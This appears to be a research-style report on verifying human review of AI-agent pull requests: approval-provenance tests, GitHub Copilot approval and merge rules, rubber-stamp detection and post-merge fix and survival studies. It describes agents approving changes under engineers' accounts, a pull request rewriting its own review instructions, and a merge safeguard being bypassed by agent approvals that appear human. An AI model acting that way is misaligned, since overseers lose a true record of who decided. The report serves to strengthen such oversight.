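The test ignores outdated evidence. It counts only each reviewer's latest review and excludes dismissed approvals. For the automated check, it uses the most recent run that started before the merge, and that run must have finished successfully by the time of the merge. Checking all 786 pull requests took roughly a thousand requests to GitHub's data service, so a team could easily run the test every week.

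One fairly typical pull request at Bashi AI changed 922 lines. It came from an engineer's account, and all four of its original commits carried an agent's mark. It passed the required check, but a script then updated its branch from the main branch, which created a new revision. Another engineer's account approved that revision, the check passed on it, and Manji's account merged it 0.7 minutes later. The merge passes the test because both the approval and the check apply to the new revision. The merge would have failed the test if the only approval had been for the original four commits.

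The test can find merges that look approved in a simple count. On 14 October, an agent combined a chain of eight pull requests by merging seven of them into other working branches in 58 seconds. An engineer had approved all of them, but six failed the test. Each merge changed the next pull request in the chain, so that pull request's approval applied to an older revision, and the checks on the new revisions began only 8 to 11 minutes after the merges. The team's rule didn't cover working branches, and an engineer approved the combined change again before it reached the main branch.

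All 263 later merges passed the test, but this mainly shows that branch protection was on, because protection blocks any merge that would fail. Before 3 October, protection sometimes lapsed, and 18 of the 59 merges between 28 September and 2 October failed the test.

Passing the test doesn't show that a person read the change or decided to accept it. All 71 merges with agent-submitted approvals passed. Passing also doesn't show that the required check was any good, since a check that examines almost nothing can still succeed.

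It can't detect conditions attached to an approval, either. Shortly after the study period, an engineer approved two pull requests on condition that the team also fixed a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged both pull requests even though the team hadn't fixed the figure. The record appeared to show that the engineer had approved them unconditionally.

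### What GitHub lets its own agents do

GitHub has different rules for the agent that writes code and the one that reviews it. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compared the documentation for four coding agents with the companies' terms of service. As of August 2026, GitHub's documentation stated that Copilot's coding agent "cannot approve or merge a pull request" and that a person must review and merge its drafts.

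GitHub does not count the requester's own approval of a Copilot pull request, but this protects only repositories that require approvals. In other repositories, the person who requested the change can merge it alone.

Copilot's reviewing agent has been able to approve pull requests since 1 September 2026, if an administrator allows it. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready, but GitHub doesn't count this as an approval. Companies can keep Copilot's approvals off everywhere or let individual organisations and repositories choose. A repository's administrators can also limit the approvals to certain files. For example, the online shop might let Copilot approve changes to help pages but leave approval of payment code to people.

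According to GitHub's documentation, a new commit cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a person's. In a repository that requires one approval, Copilot's can be the only one. GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents warns that Copilot may miss problems in large or complex changes and advises users to supplement its reviews with careful human review. Each project's rules determine whether human review is required.

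Copilot follows review instructions stored in the repository. According to GitHub, it reads them from the branch containing the proposed changes, so a pull request can change the instructions for its own review. Cursor also has a product that can approve low-risk changes, but Farrag and Saber note that when a pull request edits the approval policy, Cursor uses the existing version or requires a person to review it. A GitHub administrator could probably get similar protection by not letting Copilot approve changes to the instruction files.

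The rule that Copilot can't merge is less strict than it sounds, because GitHub also has a feature called Agent Merge. When someone turns it on for a pull request, a Copilot session fixes whatever is blocking the merge, such as a failed check, and then merges the change as soon as the repository's rules allow. A person still decides to merge, but may do so before the final version exists. If the repository doesn't require approvals, nobody has to look at Copilot's last fixes.

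In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second AI model by default blocks the agent from approving its own pull request or merging one that no human has approved, according to Farrag and Saber. A person can override the block. This safeguard could fail if another agent has approved the change through a person's account, because the approval would appear to come from a human.

GitHub's audit log, a separate history of actions in an organisation, has more information about agents than the pull request does. It can record that an AI agent took an action, which session the action came from and who initiated that session. This could help an investigator trace a Copilot merge back to the person who turned on Agent Merge. The log would be less useful at a company like Bashi AI, because GitHub probably can't tell when an outside agent is using a developer's login. The person who initiated a session may also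 never have judged its result.

Farrag and Saber also found that the log keeps review events for only 180 days and doesn't distinguish approvals from ordinary comments. They conclude that, seven months after a merge, nobody can tell from these records who endorsed the change. That goes too far, because the pull request separately records each review's verdict, which Manji's test uses. However, the record linking an approval to an agent could disappear.

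### Making the decision visible

The most obvious remedy is to give each agent its own account. If Tom's agent approved a change under its own name, his colleagues could see that Tom hadn't necessarily been involved. Another project that found this problem moved its agent to a separate identity in October 2026, according to Manji.

Agents with separate accounts can still give approvals that count, because on GitHub the permission to open pull requests includes permission to review them. Manji proposes listing only people as the code's owners and requiring an owner's approval for every merge. Agents could still write code, comment and carry out merges, but their approvals wouldn't satisfy the rule. Only people could change the protection settings.

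This works only if agents can't use the owners' accounts. An agent with Tom's login could approve as Tom, however carefully the team wrote its list of owners. Telling the agent not to is weak protection. Of 45 standing corrections that Manji's team wrote for its agents, 35 were instructions with no technical control to enforce them.

The extra work would be manageable at Bashi AI. If the 71 merges were spread evenly over ten working days, people would have had to approve about seven more pull requests a day. Some would have needed approval more than once, because new commits cancelled earlier approvals on about a quarter of the team's pull requests. In 29 of the 106 cancellations, the new commit had only brought the branch up to date. One engineer said that approving an unchanged diff again took almost no effort, so a busy team might understandably hand that job to an agent. Reducing these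 repeat approvals may make it easier for teams to keep approvals human.

The last remedy is to record the decision itself in a place where agents can't write. Priya's entry might say that she accepted a particular revision at 14:05 after reading an agent's review and testing the postage to three islands. If her agent could write the same entry, it would prove very little. Manji therefore recommends something no agent can access, such as an approval from an account only the person can use. A session number in the text of a review can help an investigator find the right transcript, but the agent may have written that number too.

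A team also has to agree on what an approval means. At Bashi AI, one engineer's approval meant that they had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, not that they had read every line. Someone at another company might assume that the engineer had done both. A reviewer who has conditions should put them in a request for changes, which can block the merge until the author meets them.

Most of these remedies are still proposals. Bashi AI planned to give its agents their own identity before the audit, but three days after the study period ended they were still using Manji's account. By then, 43 of the 71 merges with agent-submitted approvals had reached the live product. Manji expects an auditor to read those approvals as the technical lead's unless the company explains otherwise.

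Until a team has better records, it should count merges like these separately, as cases where nobody knows who decided. The share of Bashi AI's merges that no person decided on would be 0% if all 71 were counted as human decisions and 27% if all were counted as agents' decisions, and the records aren't enough to establish either figure.

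## Telling a rubber stamp from a substantive review

Even when it is certain that a person approved a change, they may not have examined it. A review is substantive if the reviewer examined the change in a way that could have led them to alter or stop it; otherwise, the approval is a rubber stamp. GitHub doesn't record what the reviewer would have done if the code had been wrong, so researchers have to infer it from traces such as timing and comments. Each of these can make a rubber stamp look like a substantive review, or the reverse.

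### Time and size

The simplest signal is how fast the reviewer would have had to read, which is the number of changed lines divided by the hours between the pull request becoming ready for review and its approval. If Tom approves 600 changed lines six minutes after Priya marks them ready, he would have had to read 6,000 lines an hour.

A rate that high suggests Tom didn't read the diff, but he may have read it while it was a draft, or sat next to Priya while she and the agent worked on it. The change may also be trivial despite its size. Renaming a function on 300 lines shows up as 600 changes, because GitHub counts each edited line as one deletion and one addition.

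A low rate is much less informative, because elapsed time includes the time a pull request waits in a queue and so is only an upper limit on reading time. If Tom first opens Priya's change after two days and approves it at once, his rate is 12.5 lines an hour. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that as reviewers gained experience, they took 3.5 times as long to review agents' pull requests but put 22% less effort into comments on the code.

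Adding up each reviewer's approvals and changed lines in every 60-minute window partly corrects for the time pull requests spend waiting in the queue. If Tom approves 15 pull requests with 4,500 changed lines between two and three o'clock, and all of them had been waiting since the day before, each approval looks unhurried by itself, but the hourly total looks rushed. He could still have read them all that morning and submitted the approvals together. The hourly totals also won't reveal someone who rubber-stamps one change a day.

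### How fast is too fast?

The best-known limits on review speed come from Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed every change to MeetingPlace, a conferencing product, over ten months ending in May 2006. SmartBear, which made the review software, analysed 2,500 reviews. In its CM Crossroads summary, SmartBear recommends reviewing at most 200 to 400 lines at a time, at no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour. Above 1,000 lines an hour, it thinks the reviewer probably isn't looking at the code at all.

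In SmartBear's study of code review at Cisco, 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average. But reviewers' speeds varied widely, even on the same code. The review software's defect records weren't reliable enough, so the analysts counted defects by reading the discussions in 300 of the reviews. SmartBear was selling the software, and its website quotes the Cisco team calling it "the best product out there". Conley also points out, in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, that the study had no control group.

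Reviews that find more defects may be slower because each defect takes time to write up, not because slow reading finds more. Older figures also fit this explanation. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) cites a 1991 study in which inspectors found errors in 3.7% of lines at 150 lines an hour, 1.5% at 450 and 0.8% at 750. That is about six or seven errors an hour at every speed. The fast inspectors may have missed errors or had cleaner code to read.

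*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports the share of defects that two kinds of review found in one organisation. Developers checking their own code at over 700 lines an hour found 14% of the defects present, while colleagues inspecting code at a little over 200 lines an hour found 68%. Because these are shares rather than counts, cleaner code can't so easily explain the gap. But speed wasn't the only difference between the groups, since authors tend to overlook their own mistakes.

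Measured review speed also depends on how a team counts lines. In *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013), inspectors read about 630 lines an hour, which is above the recommended rates but in line with other industry experience. The rate was high partly because the count included blank lines and comments, and partly because checklists directed the inspectors to certain parts of the code and they read the rest faster.

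The evidence is too loose to use 400 lines an hour as a cutoff for individual reviews. A rate of 1,000 lines an hour is more useful as a plausibility check because it leaves a wide margin. At that rate, Tom's 600 lines would have taken 36 minutes, and he had six. Even if half the lines were blank or comments, he would have needed 18 minutes. Unless he had seen the code before, he almost certainly didn't read all of it.

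Checking review speed hardly works on small changes. At 1,000 lines an hour, a reviewer needs 72 seconds for a 20-line pull request, about the median size on GitHub. The owner of wavesurfer.js merged the 19-line fix after four minutes, a rate of 285 lines an hour. That is within SmartBear's recommended range, but the fix didn't work.

### Comments, requests and the commits that follow

A comment on a specific line is better evidence that someone opened the diff than an approval alone. A useful count covers line comments that people other than the author wrote before the merge, excluding instructions to agents. If a reviewer writes "this misses the Isle of Wight" next to a postage rule, they have probably read at least that rule.

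The number of line comments on a pull request is weak evidence of whether the review was substantive. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a study in which the median pull request had no line comments, whether an agent or a person had written it. A reviewer can also ask an AI model for three comments on the diff and paste them in under their own name.

Comments are hard to sort by their wording. Duma and colleagues tried to separate substantive feedback from routine remarks, but the two overlapped so much that the team combined them into one category. It contains 7,175 human comments on agents' pull requests, ranging from detailed criticism of a design to "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me"), so that number is not a count of judgements about code.

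Comments that mention existing code outside the change are a more specific sign of substantive review. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* found that 6.5% of 92,042 line comments on agents' pull requests mentioned such code. In one project, a reviewer's entire comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function", which referred to a function in a file the agent hadn't touched. Nobody could have written that from the diff alone, but an AI reviewer with access to the repository could have. Reviewers who belonged to a project also mentioned outside code no more often than other reviewers did. It's therefore unclear how well these comments indicate knowledge of the project.

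Formal change requests show that a reviewer is willing to refuse a pull request. A reviewer's change-request rate is the number of their reviews that request changes divided by the number that either request changes or approve. If a reviewer has approved 300 pull requests and never formally requested changes, someone should ask why. There may be a good reason, because many reviewers put their requests in ordinary comments. A reviewer can also have a respectable rate without reading any code, for instance by formally requesting that every author update the changelog.

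The signal closest to the definition of a substantive review is a commit made in response to a comment. If someone comments on a line and a later commit edits that line before the merge, the review probably altered the change, though perhaps only by correcting a spelling mistake. This signal misses good questions that need no new code, such as when a reviewer asks why an island is missing and learns that nobody lives there. It also appears when a coding agent responds to an AI reviewer, so only comments from people's accounts should count, though an AI may have drafted those too.

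### The final revision, tests and local runs

Even a careful review can fail to cover the merged code if the branch changed after approval. Manji's test detects this by requiring that the approval be for the final revision. But it also fails merges whose last commit only updated the branch from the main branch. Comparing the approved revision with the final one, ignoring changes from the main branch, would avoid those failures. Neither check detects a rubber stamp on the final revision.

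Evidence that a reviewer ran the code is rarer. The signs include comments that report a command, its output or a screenshot, and tests that someone added after a reviewer asked for them. A passing automated check doesn't count, because it runs whether or not anyone reviews the change. A reviewer can also copy test results from the agent's description without running anything.

Most local runs of a pull request's code probably leave no trace on GitHub. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 200 practitioners gave substantive answers about how they had adapted their reviewing to AI-written pull requests, and 125 of them described deeper checks, such as checking tests, security and how the code behaves when they run it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that practitioners put more weight on independent reasoning than on tests or explanations before approving AI-written code, and reasoning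 is even harder to see there. Both papers had 239 respondents, so they may describe the same survey. Both also rely on self-reports, which may describe more thorough reviewing than people do when they are busy.

### A hand inspection of 364 merges

Counting signals automatically can miss context, so Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read a sample by hand in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* They took closed pull requests from AIDev, whose agents date from 2025, and kept only those from repositories with at least 500 stars. Two people independently classified each of 364 merged pull requests by what happened before the merge.

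| Agent | Inspected | Agent revised after feedback | Reviewer added commits | Neither | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 167 | 0 | 1 | 165 | 1 |
| Devin | 107 | 14 | 11 | 74 | 8 |
| Copilot | 49 | 13 | 16 | 11 | 9 |
| Cursor | 33 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 2 |
| Claude Code | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| **All** | **364** | **28** | **28** | **288** | **20** |

In 79.1% of the merges, no agent revised its work after feedback and no reviewer added commits. The share was 99% for Codex, 69% for Devin and 22% for Copilot. Codex made up nearly half the sample, and without it the overall share would be 62%.

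Those 288 merges weren't necessarily rubber stamps, because a reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who reads nothing. At Cisco, 61% of the sampled reviews found no defects, where a defect was any code change that wouldn't have happened without the review. Most of the Cisco reviews would therefore also have been counted in the "neither" column.

Differences between agents can also arise without careless review, because Codex's users do more of their checking in private than Copilot's users do. Peralta and colleagues suggest that Devin and Copilot may also have worked in projects with stricter rules.

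The other two columns do not prove that a review was thorough either. Reviewers who got involved mostly dealt with missing tests, the setup of automated checks and the project's conventions, rather than what the code was supposed to do. The two readers agreed on the category of every merged pull request, which shows that the categories are easy to recognise, but not that they measure how carefully anyone reviewed the code.

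Peralta and colleagues describe the sample as "human-reviewed" because they removed pull requests without any human comments. But they also report that a third of the rejected pull requests they read had no visible comments or failed checks, so the filter can't have removed every pull request without human comments. It may have removed only those with comments from bots but not from people. Some of the 288 merges may therefore have had no human reviewer at all, which is a different problem from a rubber stamp.

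### VeeReview and evidence of testing

Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, asked whether a pull request contains evidence that someone checked the change, whoever that was. Their tool, VeeReview, matches four kinds of work with four kinds of evidence:

- a stated requirement, with evidence that the change meets it;
- a change to the behaviour of the whole system, with a test of the whole system;
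- a change to how parts of the system connect, with a test of those parts together;
- a change to the logic of one part, with a test of that part, known as a unit test.

A language model judges the first three. For unit tests, a fixed rule checks whether the pull request includes a test or the repository already has a test file with a matching name. VeeReview applies the label "build-only" when the work is there but the evidence is missing.

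Dautovi and Wu compared 1,454 agent pull requests from AIDev with 1,454 written by people, matched by repository, date and approximate size. VeeReview showed lower build-only rates for agents on all four measures, although Dautovi and Wu had expected agents to leave more work without evidence. The rates were 56.8% for agents and 70.1% for people on system tests, and 42.3% and 48.4% on unit tests. The gap on integration tests was small enough to be due to chance.

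VeeReview failed its own checks, which weakens these otherwise encouraging results. Dautovi and Wu had required in advance that it agree with human labels at least 80% of the time on each kind of evidence. Two people who hadn't worked on the tool labelled 25 pull requests without seeing its verdicts, then settled their disagreements together with its developer. VeeReview agreed with the final labels 4%, 32%, 60% and 44% of the time, in the order listed above.

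The human labels weren't reliable either. The two raters' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.154, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Dautovi and Wu had required at least 0.61. The data can't show whether the tool is poor or the question is too vague for anyone to answer consistently. When Dautovi and Wu ran VeeReview three times on 19 pull requests, its verdicts on individual kinds of evidence also differed in 25% of comparisons between runs.

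The unit-test rule gave the same answer every time, and its results for agents differed from the language model's. Agents' pull requests linked to a reported issue more often than people's (29.7% against 11.6%) and included tests more often. After an adjustment for these differences and for size, agents no longer had a clear lead on unit tests, but they kept one on everything the language model judged. Dautovi and Wu conclude that a language model's judgment partly reflects how a pull request is presented. Anyone planning to use an AI model to tell substantive reviews from rubber stamps should expect the same problem.

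Good presentation may also influence human reviewers. At Cisco, authors added explanatory notes to about 15% of changes before review, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. SmartBear read 300 of these reviews and concluded that authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes. Conley thought it more likely that the explanations made reviewers less inclined to disagree. If Conley is right, a fluent description from an agent could make a review less thorough without affecting its timing.

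VeeReview can't identify rubber stamps. Tests may have run somewhere that the pull request doesn't mention, as Dautovi and Wu note, and evidence the author supplies doesn't show that the reviewer looked at it.

### Classifying 200 merges

Since no single signal is reliable, it makes sense to combine them and to allow for cases that nobody can decide. Suppose a project merges 200 agent pull requests in a quarter, each with an approval from someone other than the person who ran the agent. For each one, the team downloads the time it became ready, the approval, the commits and the comments. It leaves generated files out of the line counts and then applies three rules:

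- **Substantive:** the approver commented on the code, a later commit edited the lines in question, and the approval covers the final revision, apart from updates from the main branch.
- **No trace of examination:** the approver wrote nothing about the code, and the approval came so fast that reading the diff would have meant more than 1,000 lines an hour.
- **Undetermined:** everything else.

Five of the pull requests look like this:

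| Lines | Ready to approval | Approver's comments on the code | Later commit edited those lines | Approval covers final revision | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 26 hours | 3 | Yes | Yes | Substantive |
| 900 | 4 minutes | 0 | – | Yes | No trace |
| 12 | 3 minutes | 0 | – | Yes | Undetermined |
| 450 | 2 days | 0 | – | Yes | Undetermined |
| 260 | 5 hours | 2 | Yes | No, 180 lines came later | Undetermined |

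The approver commented on the code in 92 of the 200 pull requests, and in 62 of those a later commit edited the lines they had commented on. In 12 of the 62, the agent then added new code that the approval doesn't cover, which leaves 50 substantive reviews. In the other 108 pull requests, the approver wrote nothing about the code. Of these, 80 were approved too fast for someone to have read the diff, and 28 slowly enough. The undetermined group therefore has 70 pull requests, made up of the 12 with uncovered new code, the 30 where no later commit edited the lines commented on, and the 28 slow approvals with no comment on the code.

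The team can report that 25% of the reviews were substantive, 40% showed no trace of examination and 35% were undetermined. If the labels are right, between 40% and 75% of the reviews were rubber stamps. But some labels will be wrong. A few of the 80 fast approvals may have come from colleagues who had worked on the change together, and a few of the 50 "substantive" reviews may have been labeled that way because of comments that an AI model wrote.

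### What the public record can't settle

More data from GitHub wouldn't resolve those cases. The public record can't show that a person read a change. Even with the agents' transcripts, Manji listed what any person had read as unknown. The record also can't prove that a silent approval was a rubber stamp, or that the person who posted a comment did the thinking behind it. And it can't show that a reviewer would have refused a worse change, because it contains only the changes the reviewer received.

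A study that uses only public data goes beyond its evidence if it reports that some percentage of approvals are rubber stamps. For the invented project, public data could show at most that 80 of its 200 approvals came too fast for a first reading of the diff and left no comment on the code.

### Correcting for wrong labels

A team can do better if it knows how often its rules are wrong. Treat the 80 "no trace" merges as flagged and the other 120 as unflagged. Sensitivity is the share of rubber stamps that the rules flag, and specificity is the share of substantive reviews that they leave unflagged. The flagged merges consist of the rubber stamps that the rules catch and the real reviews that they flag by mistake:

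Flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives:

True share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 40% flagged, a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the true share of rubber stamps is 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 43%, which is about 86 of the 200 merges. The rules would have correctly flagged 69 of those and wrongly flagged 11 real reviews, 80 in total.

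The corrected figure is close to the original only because the false positives and false negatives nearly cancel out. If specificity were 0.8, the true share would be 33%. If it were 0.6, the true share would be zero, because false positives alone would account for all 80 flags.

### Finding the error rates

The most direct way to measure the errors is to interview reviewers soon after they approve a pull request, provided the team samples at random from both the flagged and unflagged groups. Manji's survey of the two engineers at Bashi AI includes some useful questions, such as whether they read every changed line, what they checked themselves and what they left to automated tests. It also asked for one pull request where their review had changed the outcome and one where it had added little. Each engineer answered privately, without seeing the other's answers.

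Manji asked mostly about general habits, but estimating error rates requires asking about particular approvals. The interviewer shouldn't know which approvals the rules flagged and shouldn't be the reviewer's manager, since few people will tell their manager that they approved 900 lines without reading them.

Suppose the interviews suggest that 17 of 20 flagged approvals and 6 of 40 unflagged ones were rubber stamps. At those rates, 68 of the 80 flagged merges and 18 of the 120 unflagged ones were rubber stamps, or 86 in total. The flag's sensitivity is 68 ÷ 86, about 0.8. Of the 114 real reviews, 102 were unflagged, so its specificity is about 0.9.

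For that quarter the team doesn't need the formula, because the interviews already give 43%. The formula is useful in later quarters, when the team can apply the same error rates without interviewing everyone again. This works only while the reviewers and the changes stay similar. If people learn that fast approvals get flagged, some will wait half an hour before clicking "approve", and the sensitivity will fall.

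Small samples also leave a lot of uncertainty. If 6 of 40 sampled unflagged approvals are rubber stamps, the true proportion among all unflagged approvals could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 29%. Over that range alone, the overall share would vary from about 38% to 51%.

In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, the uncorrected data suggested that the odds of a comment naming outside code rose by 56% with each tenfold increase in a repository's size. After a correction based on 300 labelled comments, the estimate fell to 22%, and the margin of error included no rise at all. The paper's search also found 59% of such references on agents' pull requests but only 39% of those on people's. A team that compares agents with people should therefore measure the error rates for each separately, because its search rules may otherwise create a false difference between them.

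Viewing logs are one way to check what people say in interviews. Meta (2022) tracks "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spend looking at a change. The company wanted faster reviews but worried that pushing for speed would encourage rubber-stamping, so it watched for a drop in Eyeball Time as a warning. A drop could also mean that changes had become smaller. The logs can overstate reading time if someone leaves a page open over lunch, and can miss time spent reading the code in a separate editor. Staff should agree to the logging and know what it is for, particularly if it could affect their pay.

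The remaining method is to place known defects in test changes and see who approves them. This comes closest to the definition of a rubber stamp, because it tests whether the reviewer would have stopped a bad change. One missed defect is weak evidence, though, because if careful reviewers find 68% of defects, as in the organisation with the slow inspections, they will miss a single one about a third of the time. If the test change has three defects and reviewers find each one independently, a careful reviewer will miss all three only about 3% of the time. Approving that change is therefore strong evidence of a rubber stamp, and the team can check whether its rules flagged the approval.

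Some of the planted defects should be ones that an AI reviewer would miss. Otherwise, someone who pastes in its comments will pass the test. Reviewers should know that these tests take place, but not when. The team has to block the test changes from merging, since some of them will get approved.

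## Checking the result against what happens after the merge

Planting defects tests whether a reviewer would stop a bad change. To find out whether bad changes got through in ordinary work, a team has to look at what happened to the code after the merge. Suppose Tom approves two 600-line changes on the same morning, each within six minutes and without comment. One works for years, but the other charges islanders twice for postage, and a customer complains three weeks later. The two approvals look the same on the day of the merge, and both changes may pass their tests. Qi and colleagues found that, for most merged performance fixes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the unfixed code.

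### Outcomes and how to trace them

| Outcome | What counts | How to trace it to a pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up fix | A later change that corrects a fault the pull request introduced | Find later fixes to the same files, then read both changes |
| Revert | A later change that undoes the pull request | Search later commit messages for reverts that name it |
| Survival | The share of added lines that nobody has changed or deleted by a set date | Follow each line through later versions |
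| Churn | The amount of rework soon after the change (definitions vary) | Count later edits to the same lines or files |
| Security flaw | A weakness the pull request introduced | Run a scanner on the code before and after the change |
| Production incident | A failure in the running service | Match the operator's incident report to a deployment, then to a merge |

Survival and churn don't show why the code changed. Someone may rewrite a postage rule because it was wrong, or because the shop has started delivering to another country.

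It is hard to trace a fault automatically to the commit that introduced it. The usual method is the SZZ algorithm, which takes the lines that a fix deletes and looks up the commits that last changed them. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) explains that SZZ can identify the wrong commit, because a fix may also delete lines unrelated to the fault, and that it finds nothing when a fix only adds lines. If an agent's postage rule leaves out the Isle of Wight, the fix may be one new line, which SZZ can't connect to the agent's change.

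Published revert rates differ widely. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) reports 90-day revert rates of 11.5% for people's merged pull requests, 6.1% for Codex's and 14.5% for Devin's, in data ending in July 2025. Khosravani and Mockus found that developers reverted only 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, 32% less often than people's, which implies about 1.6% for people. The gap between the studies probably has more to do with method than with counting commits instead of pull requests. Kraishan's search appears to count any revert that touches the pull request's most-changed file, even if it undoes somebody else's work. At least 8,000 of Kraishan's 17,756 Codex merges also come from outside the 810 repositories used for the human baseline.

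Security results conflict too. Kraishan searched added lines for risky patterns, such as passwords written into the code, and found at least one in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, ran a security scanner before and after each commit and found 1.14 times as many new warnings per changed line in agents' code as in people's, and 1.51 times as many serious ones. Kraishan measured the share of pull requests with a match, while Xia and Miller measured warnings per changed line, and both measures include warnings that may be harmless.

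Production incidents matter most to customers and are the hardest to study from outside. Often only the operator can trace a failure to a deployment, then to a merge, and then to an agent. A useful account would also include whether anyone had reviewed the change and how many similar changes caused no trouble. None of the studies discussed here measures incidents, so they can't show how often unreviewed agent code brings down a service.

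### Follow-up fixes

The most direct evidence on fixes comes from *Who Finishes the Job?*, which covers AIDev's merged pull requests in repositories with at least 500 stars. For each one, the researchers looked for a later pull request that merged in the same repository within 30 days, that the dataset labels as a fix, and that edited at least one of the same files. They ignored shared changelogs, generated files and other files that nearly every pull request touches.

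These rules flag too much, since 22.9% of agents' merges had a candidate fix. Two of the researchers therefore read 50 pairs and judged whether the later pull request fixed the specific change the earlier one had introduced, and they agreed on 45. A language model then judged the other 4,716 pairs. One researcher rechecked 30 of the fixes the model had confirmed for agents' merges and 30 for people's, and found that 27 were correct in each group.

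Among pull requests merged up to 28 June 2025, 3.68% of those by agents (74 of 2,012) and 2.34% of those by people (95 of 4,063) later had a confirmed fix. Within the 218 repositories that had merges from both, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a margin of error from 1.10 to 2.39. Half of the fixes came within a week.

The overall gap is about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merges. The true rates are probably higher for both groups, because the search misses later fixes and fixes in other files. The comparison also doesn't adjust for pull request size, and larger pull requests can contain more faults.

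When an agent's merged pull request was later fixed, the same agent opened the fix 69.6% of the time, so working habits may explain part of the gap. Someone who merges an agent's first attempt, notices a fault and asks for a correction ends up with two pull requests. A developer writing by hand might have found the same fault before opening a pull request at all.

### Survival and churn

Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, found that code written by agents changes sooner than code written by people. They collected pull requests from June to August 2025 by Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Jules, Devin and people. From the merged pull requests, they sampled 1,560 commits for each agent and 1,560 for people. They usually took the first commit in a pull request, then checked whether all the lines it added were still there after three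 days, one week and three weeks.

People's commits survived intact more often than any agent's at every interval, with nearly half intact after three days. Agents' code also had more churn, which Popescu and colleagues define as new or changed lines divided by all changed lines in the files. The differences were mostly small. For survival, they ranged from 0.05 to 0.14 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation.

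Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) found a more favourable result for agents in *Will It Survive?*. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories until the end of 2025. By then, developers or agents had changed 28.0% of agents' lines and 34.5% of people's, with each pull request weighted equally. Within the same repository, the hazard ratio was 0.83, meaning that at any given moment an agent's surviving line was 17% less likely to change than a person's. The advantage came from Copilot and Codex, while Devin's code survived about as well as people's. When every line was weighted equally, a few huge pull requests dominated, and the difference between agents and people was no longer clear.

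Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. Rahman and colleagues found no difference in the first two weeks and the largest difference after 90 days, whereas Popescu and colleagues stopped at three weeks. They also measured from the commit instead of the merge, so some of the lines they count as lost may have changed during review, which would make a carefully reviewed agent look worse.

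Requiring every line to survive also penalises large changes. If each line had a 0.2% chance of changing within three weeks, a 60-line commit would survive intact 89% of the time and a 376-line commit 47% of the time. Those were roughly the median sizes of people's and Claude Code's pull requests in the study. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Codex's pull requests were about as small as people's.

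The choice of projects also affects the results. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) applied an approximation of the Popescu design to their own data. After three weeks, the share of lines still unchanged was 81.8% for Claude Code, 88.6% for Devin, 91.7% for people, 93.2% for Codex and 96.1% for Copilot. When they compared code within the same repositories, only Copilot's clearly differed from people's, and it lasted longer.

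They also tried 88 combinations of measurement choices, 44 for Devin and 44 for the other four agents together. The four agents' code lasted longer than people's in 24 combinations and changed sooner in one, while the other 19 showed no clear difference. For Devin, 40 of the 44 showed no clear difference. But only 31 repositories contained both Devin's and people's code, so the study could have detected a difference within repositories only if it was about threefold or larger.

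### Do agents' changes need more correction?

*Who Finishes the Job?* cites an earlier version of *Will It Survive?* for the finding that developers change agents' code less often than people's. The earlier version also found that developers changed agents' code more often to correct it than to adapt it, which was not true of people's code. The revised version of *Will It Survive?* no longer supports a notable difference in the reasons for changes. Corrections made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' code and 32.5% of those that changed people's.

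Sorting commits by keywords can easily create such differences. For example, a search for "auth" as a sign of security work also matches the "Co-authored-by" trailer that agents add. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman and colleagues sorted commits with language models instead and used 618 hand-labelled commits to adjust for the models' error rates. After this adjustment, corrections made up about a quarter of the changes to both agents' and people's code, with no clear difference between the two.

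Xia and Miller followed 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026 and found that agents' and people's lines changed at similar rates overall, but agents' lines were corrected at a 49% higher rate. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. Code can therefore survive about as long as other code while needing more repairs, if developers change it less often for other reasons.

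This result also depends on how researchers label corrections. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data, the correction rate for agents' code was 32% lower than for people's code when corrections were labelled by keyword, and 37% higher when a language model labelled them. Neither difference was statistically significant. The evidence, including the follow-up fixes, leans towards agents' code needing somewhat more correction, but it doesn't show whether a reviewer would have caught the faults.

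### Reviewed and unreviewed merges

Xia and Miller come closest to answering that question. For each of 177 projects, they calculated the ratio of the rate at which agent-written lines changed to the rate for human-written lines, then looked for project characteristics associated with a higher ratio. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of pull requests merged without review was associated with a ratio about 6% higher.

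That is weak evidence that review prevents faults. The margin of error runs from almost nothing to about 12%, and the six characteristics that Xia and Miller tested explain, together, only 6% of the variation between projects. The ratio counts every change to a line, including new features. The study compares projects, so the lines that needed rework may be ones that somebody did review. Xia and Miller suggest that weaker safeguards go with more rework, but they also estimate a higher ratio for projects that changed more test files. That estimate could be due to chance.

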